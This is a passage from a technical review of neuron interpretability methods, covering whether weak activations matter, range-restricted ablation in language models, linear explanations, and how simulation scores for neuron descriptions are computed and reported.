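Averaged over all channels, the top 0.2% of images account for 1.5% of the total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. If every image had the same effect, the top 10% would account for 10%. Subtracting each cumulative share from the next gives the share for each band, and dividing that by the band's share of the images gives the effect per image.

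| Images, ranked by activation | Share of total effect, all layers | Effect per image, all layers (average = 1) | Effect per image, first layer | Effect per image, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 8.6 | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.03% to 0.2% | 1.3% | 7.4 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 4.8 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 2% to 10% | 21.2% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 10% to 50% | 46.0% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
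| Bottom 50% | 22.5% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

People can cite these results to justify either labeling units from their top examples or describing the whole range. An image in the top 0.2% matters about 7.6 times as much as the average image and 17 times as much as one in the bottom half, but 98.5% of the effect lies outside the top 0.2%. Oikarinen and Weng favor describing the whole range and conclude that most of a unit's inputs are important.

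The top images account for a small share of the effect partly because there are so few of them. For 0.2% of the images to account for half of the total effect, each would have to matter 250 times as much as the average image. A highly selective unit could reach such a figure. If it affected just one class and ranked that class's 50 images first, the top 0.1% would account for the entire effect. The average unit in ResNet-50 is clearly far less selective than this.

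### What the measure counts

Top Impact adds up absolute values, so effects that help on some images and hurt on others don't cancel. Suppose a unit has an impact of 10 on each of its top 100 images, and an impact of either 0.2 or −0.2, chosen at random, on each of the other 49,900. The absolute effects add up to 1,000 for the top 100 images and 9,980 for the rest, so the top 100 account for only 9% of the total. If the signs are kept, the effects on the other images typically add up to within about 45 of zero, and nearly all of the unit's net benefit comes from the top 100.

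The unsigned sum is better for explaining why the network misclassified a particular photograph, because a random push of 0.2 is a real cause of that error. The signed sum is more useful for measuring what the unit contributes to the network's accuracy. The formula for I_k already includes a sign, so it would be easy to report both.

The accuracy term can also exaggerate tiny effects. When two classes are almost tied, a very small change in their scores can change the network's answer. If the network gets 40,000 of 50,000 images right and its total loss is 50,000, one changed answer counts as much as a change of 1.25 in the total loss.

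The measured effect also depends on the value that replaces the activation. After a ReLU, a channel's average over an image is rarely exactly 0, so zeroing the channel changes the output even for images to which it hardly responds. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on 1,000 images and 0.4 on the other 49,000, and the effect on the output is proportional to the change in activation. If we replace the activations with 0, the 1,000 strongest images account for 20% of the total effect. If we use the unit's mean, 0.49, they account for 50%. If we use its usual value, 0.4, they account for all of it.

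Real units in the last block have such a background level. Oikarinen and Weng describe one unit's predicted activation as 2.45 times the presence of a crustacean, plus 1.30 times that of a wind instrument, plus 0.47, so the prediction for a picture with neither is 0.47. For the units whose values the paper lists, the 50 strongest images have activations between about 4 and 8.5, roughly ten times this background.

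This is close to the tenfold effect per image at the top of the last block. The table might therefore mostly reflect that zeroing a larger activation makes a larger change. It would be useful to compare each band's share of the effect with its share of the unit's total activation. A band matters more than its size suggests only if its share of the effect is larger. Another natural check would be to replace activations with the mean, which Oikarinen and Weng already use as a baseline when they score descriptions in the same paper.

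Ranking images by a channel's average is less informative in early layers. An edge detector finds edges somewhere in almost every photograph, so it isn't surprising that all images matter about equally in the first layer. The results also cover only one classifier. Oikarinen and Weng mention that La Rosa and colleagues found that lower activations affect predictions, which is some support from other networks. Neither finding shows that the lower activations have a meaning of their own.

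### Are weak activations interference?

The opposing view is that weak activations are mostly interference between features in superposition. Unit 136 might respond to dogs only because the network's dog feature overlaps a little with its skiing feature. The response would be real and show up in the activation bands, but calling the unit a dog detector would be a mistake.

Interference can still produce a large ablation effect. Suppose a dog picture raises a class score by 0.2 through one unit and lowers it by 0.2 through another. The two contributions cancel, but zeroing either unit alone changes the score by 0.2. Top Impact ablates one unit at a time, so it counts both changes as effects of weak activations.

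Some evidence supports this view. La Rosa and colleagues found default labels in the lowest band of most ResNet18 units, which suggests that many weak activations have no specific content. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey et al. (2025) found that for networks like AlexNet, principal components are much easier to interpret than single units and strongly affect how the network functions. A principal component is a weighted sum of many units, so some of what looks like clutter in one unit may be part of a clear signal spread over many.

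Oikarinen and Weng also replaced real activations with those predicted from a description. On a scale where 1 reproduces the network's original losses exactly and 0 is no better than using the unit's mean, their own descriptions scored 0.07 on average and older methods scored about 0.02 or less. They suspect the scores are low in large part because many units have no simple explanation. We would expect this if weak activations were interference from hundreds of features. But the descriptions and the model that predicts activations from them are also imperfect, so we can't determine the cause from a low score alone.

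A direct test would look at the sign of the effect on images from the suspected mode. For unit 136, it could work like this:

1. Collect images of dog-like animals that activate the unit moderately.
2. Replace the unit's activation on these images with its usual value on pictures without dogs or snow.
3. Record whether the loss rises or falls on each image.
4. Do the same for other images with the same original activations.

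If the response to dogs is useful, the loss should rise on clearly more than half of the dog images. If the response is interference, the loss should rise about as often as it falls, or fall more often because removing the response removes a disturbance. With 2,500 images, chance would move the share by only about 1 percentage point, so even a share of 55% would be strong evidence that the mode matters. The images in step 4 show whether any effect is particular to dogs or occurs whenever the unit is changed.

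To check for cancelling pairs, we could repeat the test on several dog-responsive units at once. If replacing all their activations does less damage than replacing just one unit's, the units were at least partly cancelling one another. The results could well differ between units. A weak response to a common and useful cue might matter while most other weak responses don't.

### Zeroing a unit only inside a concept's range

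*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) applies band-restricted ablation to language models, using a method called NeuronLens. It proposes that each concept occupies its own range of a unit's activations, so zeroing the unit only within that range should remove that concept and leave the others intact.

They tested BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on labelled texts. The main comparisons use news articles in four classes (AG-News), short messages in six classes of emotion, and encyclopedia entries in 14 classes (DBPedia). They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these labels and used versions of BERT that others had already fine-tuned. They used Llama without fine-tuning and put a few labelled examples in its prompt.

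For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Run texts of that class through the model and record each unit's activation in the penultimate layer, at the token from which the model predicts the class.
2. Rank the units by their mean absolute activation and select the top half in BERT and GPT-2, or the top 30% in Llama.
3. For each selected unit, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations on the class.
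4. On any new text, set a selected unit to 0 if its activation lies between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ, and leave it alone otherwise.

The study compares this with zeroing the selected units on every text. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the class targeted for removal and for the other classes.

| | Target class, units always zeroed | Target class, zeroed in range | Other classes, units always zeroed | Other classes, zeroed in range |
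|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other classes, but the model stayed more confident about them with the range method, which zeroes units only when their activations are in range, than with constant zeroing. The range method did better in every row of the table, but in Llama the other classes still lost 48 to 66 points. On news, GPT-2's probability for the correct answer in the other classes fell more with the range method (22 points) than with constant zeroing (16 points).

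The first two columns are similar by design, because the range contains nearly all of the target class's activations and the two methods do almost the same thing to those texts. Only the other classes can provide evidence that concepts occupy separate ranges. If their activations lie outside the target's range, performance on them should drop less.

Zeroing units only when their activations fell within the measured range also did less damage to Llama's general abilities. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) rose from 7.0 to about 8, compared with 11.6 to 12.8 when the units were always zeroed. This is probably because the ranges were measured only at the token where the model is about to name a class, and activations on ordinary text often fall outside them.

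### A bell curve for every concept

The study's argument for using ranges starts with the shape of the activations. Among texts of a single class, Llama's activations have an average skew near 0 and an average kurtosis between 3.2 and 4.0, close to the values for a bell curve. The researchers also compared each unit's cumulative distribution with that of a bell curve and accepted the unit if the two never differed by more than 10 percentage points. Depending on the dataset, 91% to 100% of Llama's units passed.

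This test is too lenient to detect activations in disconnected clusters, although they argue that it would have done so. An equal mixture of two bell curves whose means are four standard deviations apart has two distinct peaks, but it would pass because its cumulative distribution differs from that of a single bell curve by at most 9.9 percentage points. But the mixture's kurtosis would be only 1.7, so the reported averages make it unlikely that most units look like this.

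We would also expect bell curves because the study examines units in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer of the model adds its output, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. Oikarinen and Weng found residual-stream units harder to describe than others in a vision transformer. In that model's last layer, descriptions predicted the activations of these units with an average correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.35 for units that have their own nonlinearity.

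### How separate the ranges are

Even if a unit's activations for each concept form a perfect bell curve, the curves for different concepts can overlap. The abstract of *Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes the distributions of different concepts as having "minimal overlap", but the paper's appendix shows that the activations of GPT-2's unit 675 overlap completely across the four news classes. Sports and business therefore share the same range, and zeroing the unit within that range removes its contribution to both.

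Unit 675 is among the top 5% of units for all four classes, which the study treats as a sign of polysemanticity. But the ranking uses only average activation size. A unit that outputs about 20 for every text will rank highly for every class without distinguishing between them. It may simply provide a constant, so it may not be polysemantic.

The study also measured the overlap for every pair of classes in a dataset. In BERT, overlap was below 25% in 52% to 86% of comparisons, which fits the abstract reasonably well. In Llama, it was below 25% in only 4% of comparisons between emotions and above 50% in 76% of them. BERT's training on these labels may have separated the classes near the output, where the model has to distinguish them. In GPT-2, the classes overlap substantially in early layers and start to separate around layers 5 and 6. Separate ranges may therefore be more a feature of layers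 that prepare a classification than a general way of storing concepts.

A wide range increases the overlap between concepts. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 98.8% of a concept's activations. The next table shows how much of another concept's activations the same range contains, if both follow bell curves of the same width.

| Distance between the two means, in standard deviations | Share of the other concept inside the range |
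|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 30.9% |
| 4 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

When the two concepts' mean activations are one standard deviation apart, a difference that would be easy to see on a plot, zeroing the unit in the target's range also zeroes it on 93% of the other concept's texts. A narrower range is more selective but misses more of the target. A range of one standard deviation on either side of the target's mean contains 68% of the target's activations and 48% of the other concept's. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* says in its limitations that the distributions still partly overlap and that the method can't fully separate the concepts in a polysemantic unit.

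### Fewer zeros or the right zeros

The researchers zero up to 384 of GPT-2's 768 units at once, and about 920 of Llama's 3,072. If another class's mean is two standard deviations away in every selected GPT-2 unit, about 31% of those units, or 119, are not zeroed on a typical text from that class, so the network loses about 265 units instead of 384.

That reduction alone could explain much of the benefit. The study found that GPT-2's accuracy drops steeply once constant zeroing covers more than half of its units, so zeroing fewer should help regardless of which ones are chosen. A control could zero as many of the selected units on each text as the range method does, but pick them at random. If accuracy on the other classes fell by the same amount as with the range method, the benefit would come from making fewer changes. A larger fall would show that the activations inside the range matter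 in their own right. The published comparisons don't include this control.

In the study's tests, replacing activations only in range also helped with replacement values other than 0. On the encyclopedia classes, when the researchers replaced Llama's selected units with their means on Wikipedia text, the other classes lost 49 to 77 points if the replacement applied to every text and 27 to 57 points if it applied only in range. Their gentlest version shrinks an activation most when it is close to the target's mean and less towards the edges of the range. With this version, the other classes lost 11 to 31 points, but some targets were removed poorly, losing as little as 24 points.

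The results for single words and punctuation marks support the idea of ranges more strongly. Llama had to predict a particular next token, such as "they" or a question mark. For "they", constant zeroing reduced accuracy by 50 points on that word and by 40 on other pronouns, while zeroing in range reduced it by 61 points on "they" and by 9 on other pronouns. For exclamation marks, zeroing in range instead of constantly cut the accuracy loss on other punctuation from 59 points to 18, while the loss on exclamation marks was about 40 points with either method. These tests used only 100 held-out examples per concept, but the differences are large.

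These results still don't settle whether weak activations are interference. Each range in this study surrounds a concept's mean activation, which may be strongly positive, close to zero or negative, and the method selects units with large average activations. An experiment on hundreds of units also can't show what one mode of one unit contributes. The test on unit 136 would show that directly. In a language model, it would require zeroing one unit, within one activation range, on texts from one response mode.

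## Writing and scoring a description of the whole range

A description of a unit should let someone who has never studied it predict which inputs activate the unit and how strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly define the goal as a human-understandable approximation of the function that turns inputs into activations. A description can fail to do this because its format can't express how strongly the unit activates, or because its author looked only at the strongest activations.

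### What different forms can express

A single phrase such as "skiing" describes one kind of input but not how strongly the unit activates on it. To test the phrase, a researcher has to assume that activation is high when it applies and low otherwise. A list of phrases, like PRISM's five descriptions per unit, can cover several response modes but doesn't show which of them activates the unit most. A logical formula such as "street AND NOT car" can also exclude inputs, but it is only true or false of each input, so it doesn't indicate activation strength either.

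La Rosa and colleagues accounted for activation strength by giving each activation band its own formula. Oikarinen and Weng object that the result is hard to understand because each unit's description has 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways. They prefer a weighted sum, such as 10 × skiing + 6 × dog, which gives each concept its own strength. But a sum can't express that a unit responds to dogs only when there is no snow, because each concept adds the same amount whatever else is in the picture.

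Vague wording can spoil any of these forms. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for units of GPT-2 XL. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". One read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the unit should respond to a question mark.

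### Linear explanations

Oikarinen and Weng call their weighted sums *linear explanations*. They split the ImageNet validation images into 70% for fitting, 10% for choosing concepts and 20% for the final test. The method then works as follows:

1. **Build the concept matrix.** Make a table P with a row for each concept and a column for each image. The entry Pᵢⱼ estimates the probability that concept i is present in image j. It comes either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that scores how well a phrase matches an image. The SigLIP version uses 8,438 concepts.
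2. **Fit sparse weights.** Let qⱼ be the unit's activation on image j. Find the weights w that minimise Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢPᵢⱼ − qⱼ)² + λR(w). The penalty R grows mainly with the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero.
3. **Select concepts greedily.** Take the ten unused concepts with the highest weights, try adding each one to the description, and keep the one that gives the best predictions. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02.
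4. **Refit.** Calculate the weights of the selected concepts again, without the penalty.

The fit uses images from the whole activation range because most of a unit's effect on the output comes from activations below its strongest ones. In the last block of ResNet-50, descriptions averaged 4.7 concepts. Skipping the greedy step and taking the five highest-weighted concepts gave almost the same scores, so that step is mainly useful for adapting the description's length to the unit.

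For unit 136, the version based on labels starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Oikarinen and Weng divided the unit's range, from 0 to its maximum, into eight equal bands and plotted the share of each class in every band. The plot showed that the unit also responds to dogs, but more weakly. In the same kind of plot, unit 140 responded to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. A label based on the top examples would be wrong for much of unit 136's range, but only too narrow for unit 140.

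The fit estimates the average activation over all images of a concept, so the weights don't show how widely individual images vary. For example, the description of another unit in the same block is 2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44. A lemur is also a mammal, so the description predicts an activation of 2.12 + 0.36 + 0.44 = 2.92 for a photograph of one, and 0.80 for any other mammal. But the unit's strongest images have activations above 5.

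The greedy search also considers only the concepts with the highest weights, so it will rarely select one that lowers the activation. Finding a suppressing feature would require a second search among the concepts with the most negative weights.

### Scoring by simulation

*Simulation* tests a description by using it to predict activations on new inputs. The predictor, or *simulator*, can be a person or a model, but it must not have access to the unit. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations h:

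ρ = average of (s − mean of s)(h − mean of h) / (σₛσₕ),

where σₛ and σₕ are the standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to them.

The choice of test inputs can greatly change a description's score. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs. Ten show skiers and activate a unit at 10, 200 show dogs and activate it at 6, and the other 790 leave it at 0. Of those 790, 100 are winter scenes without skiers. The middle column of scores uses the five photographs that activate the unit most and five random ones. The random ones happen to be one photograph of a dog and four without dogs or snow.

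| Description | Share of the ten strongest images that fit | Correlation on five top and five random images | Correlation on all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Skiing" | 100% | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| "Winter scene" | 100% | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| "Dog" | 0% | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| "Skiing or dog" | 100% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 × skiing + 6 × dog | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Winter scene" looks excellent on the small sample but is useless on the full dataset, where the unit's activation is 0 for most winter scenes. Scoring on the full dataset also has a weakness, because a few images barely affect the score. "Dog" scores 0.92 there even though it doesn't cover the ten images that activate the unit most.

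Oikarinen and Weng scored descriptions on all 10,000 images in their test set. They used a different SigLIP model as the simulator, since a model that both writes and tests a description could give a high score to its own errors. In the last block of ResNet-50, linear explanations had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. When they replaced the simulator with a CLIP model, the score for linear explanations fell to 0.30 but was still the highest of the three.

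Part of this lead could come from using four or five concepts where the other methods use one. But the extra concepts can't explain all of it, because in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, linear explanations averaged only 1.8 concepts and still scored 0.35, twice CLIP-Dissect's score. Even so, a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only 14% of the variation in a unit's activations.

### How well people predict activations

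Zimmermann and colleagues gave people a similar task without a written description. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine from the opposite end of its activation range, then decided which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units from nine vision models, with 30 participants per unit.

Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time when the new images came from the extreme ends of the range. For two of the models, ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP, Zimmermann and colleagues then took the new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations, but kept the examples that participants studied the same. Performance dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the lower percentiles. Participants who studied synthesised images instead of photographs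 were already close to chance at the 99th percentile.

Units that were easy at the extremes didn't reliably stay easy, so a clear set of top examples is weak evidence that people understand the rest of the range. But the results don't show that the content changes below the top, because the two new images are closer together in activation, which by itself makes the task harder.

Suppose a unit's activations follow a bell curve, a participant's impression of each image is its activation plus a random error, and participants correctly identify the stronger image 80% of the time when the two images are four standard deviations above and below the mean. With the same error, they would be right 69% of the time for images at the 99th and 1st percentiles, 64% at the 95th and 5th, and 59% at the 85th and 15th. Only a larger drop would suggest that the top examples misrepresent the middle of the range.

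Such experiments are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. This cost is a good reason to use automatic simulators, as long as researchers also check them against people.

### Early scores on top and random text

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made simulation popular. GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a unit of GPT-2 XL, wrote a description, and used it to predict the unit's activation on each token of other texts. According to Huang and colleagues, the score came from ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

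The mixture was used because random text is difficult to score. Bau Lab's course page *Automated Interpretability* explains that units are rarely active on it. If a unit responds to one text in 1,000, there is only a 0.5% chance that five random texts will include one that activates it. But five random texts are also too few to show that a description is too broad. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that the random sample will reveal the error.

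About 1,700 of roughly 300,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description and checked whether the unit responded. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the unit and checked whether those tokens fit the description. On average, 64% of the inputs that fit a description activated the unit, and the description covered only 50% of the inputs that activated it. One unit with the description "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

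Huang and colleagues counted any activation above 0 as a response, so some of the uncovered inputs may have produced weak activations, which a description based on the strongest texts was not meant to explain. The test is therefore harsh on GPT-4's descriptions as summaries of the strongest activations, but it is a fair test of whether they describe the whole range. Bills and colleagues' own checks also suggested that most of the descriptions do not. Oikarinen and Weng report that when Bills and colleagues replaced real activations with predicted ones and measured the effect on random text alone, most descriptions scored close to 0.

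### Practice in 2025 and 2026

More recently, the research group EleutherAI has looked more closely at the choice of score. It describes a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". For this unit, the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A good score has to penalise both, but EleutherAI warns that simulation scoring in the style of Bills and colleagues favours descriptions that cover most activating text, even if they are too broad.

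Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for the scores. They took the correct labels for a concept and either removed half at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added extra labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Of the 18 scores they examined, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and AUPRC (the area under a precision–recall curve) passed. Correlation computed on a mixture of top and random inputs failed, as did asking raters whether a description fits the strongest examples.

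The area under the ROC curve, or *AUC*, also failed. PRISM's study used this kind of score, which compares matching inputs with control inputs. In the invented dataset above, "skiing" would have a perfect AUC of 1 although it misses all 200 dogs.

This matters for Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, because AUC is one of their main measures. LINE searches for a phrase that activates a unit of a vision model as strongly as possible:

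1. Start with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit most and five chosen at random.
2. Have a language model propose a new concept based on the names and scores so far.
3. Generate five images of the concept and average the unit's activation over them.
4. Add the concept and its score to the list, and repeat ten times.
5. Have the language model propose a summary of the three best concepts, score it in the same way, and return the best concept overall.

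For a unit whose early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", the search found "weightlifting". On average, the language model had proposed the winning label for about a quarter of the units. This is an advantage over a fixed vocabulary, but the search is a form of activation maximization carried out with words. It selects for the strongest response mode, and nothing in it preserves weaker ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE may follow only one direction in a polysemantic unit, and report that using several labels from the list improves the result.

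LINE's average AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that AUC fails the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, so they also measured correlation over whole datasets of photographs. LINE again came first overall, with a correlation of about 0.047, against 0.041 for the next best method. They conclude that its labels match the full range of activations and not just the top. The scores can be used to compare methods, but a correlation of 0.047 accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation, so a single LINE label describes very little of the range.

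These correlations aren't comparable with those from Oikarinen and Weng. Both studies used the same SigLIP simulator to score CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, but LINE's study reports a correlation of 0.033 and Oikarinen and Weng report 0.19. The studies differed in vocabulary, number of units and how they turned SigLIP's output into predictions. A score is therefore most useful when compared with another description's score under identical conditions.

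*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a verification step after proposing a concept and reports a *mean activation rate*, which measures how well a description agrees with the unit's behaviour. This measure also works for hidden units, unlike a comparison with class names. As with LINE, checking that a proposed concept activates the unit can show that a label is wrong, but not that it is complete.

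### Descriptions that fail causal tests

A description can predict a unit's activations but be a poor guide to how the network uses them. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a unit that responds to full stops. The network might use this unit to signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or to count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested this by exchanging activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a unit carries the year, copying its activation from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, exchanging the activations of whole groups of units.

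On most tasks, units selected by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as units selected at random. Only the units for numbers did better. Units selected because their activations correlated with the relevant tokens had a much larger effect in every case, so the tests could detect useful units. Huang and colleagues found no task in which exchanging a single unit's activation changed the answer.

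The comparison is strong evidence against using these descriptions to decide which units to edit, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about the inputs. If hundreds of units share the information about a year, one of them can respond to years quite reliably and still have no visible effect on the output by itself. A report should therefore give the score for predicting activations separately from any results about effects on the output.

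### Scoring each band

A description can have a high overall correlation and still fail in a small band. In the invented dataset, the description 6 × dog has a correlation of 0.92, but its average prediction for the top band is 0, while the real average is 10. Listing the predicted and real averages for every band shows the error. Calculating a separate correlation within each band works less well, because activations in a narrow band vary so little that even a good description may score near 0.

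For descriptions without weights, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses two measures for each band. *Activation coverage* is the share of the band's activations that fall on regions with the label. *Detection accuracy* is the share of the label's regions where the activation falls in that band. These measures correspond to the share of a band and the share of a concept in the earlier table for kinds A and B, and a description needs both.

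Sampling by band can still give a fair overall score. Suppose a researcher labels all ten skiers, 40 of the 200 dogs and 40 of the 790 inactive images. Counting each labelled dog 5 times and each labelled inactive image 19.75 times restores the original proportions, so 90 labels can estimate the correlation for all 1,000 images. However, one labelling error among the inactive images also counts almost 20 times.

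### A reporting checklist

The last column shows a report on the invented unit, with the description 10 × skiing + 6 × dog.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Its source and size, and whether any of it helped to write the description | 1,000 photographs, none used to write the description |
| Summary function | How each input gets one number, and whether this is before or after the nonlinearity | Mean of the activation grid, after the ReLU |
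| Bands sampled | The limits of each band, the number of inputs in it and the number labelled | Exactly 0: 790 images, 40 labelled. Above 0 and up to 8: 200 images, 40 labelled. Above 8: 10 images, all labelled |
| Modes found | The frequency and typical strength of each mode | Dogs: 20% of images, activation 6. Skiing: 1% of images, activation 10 |
| Score by band | The real and predicted averages in each band, and the overall correlation with each band weighted by its size | 0 and 0, 6 and 6, 10 and 10; overall correlation 1.00 |
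| Not examined | Parts of the range, datasets and tests that the work left out | Negative sums before the ReLU, other collections of images, and the effect of either mode on the output |
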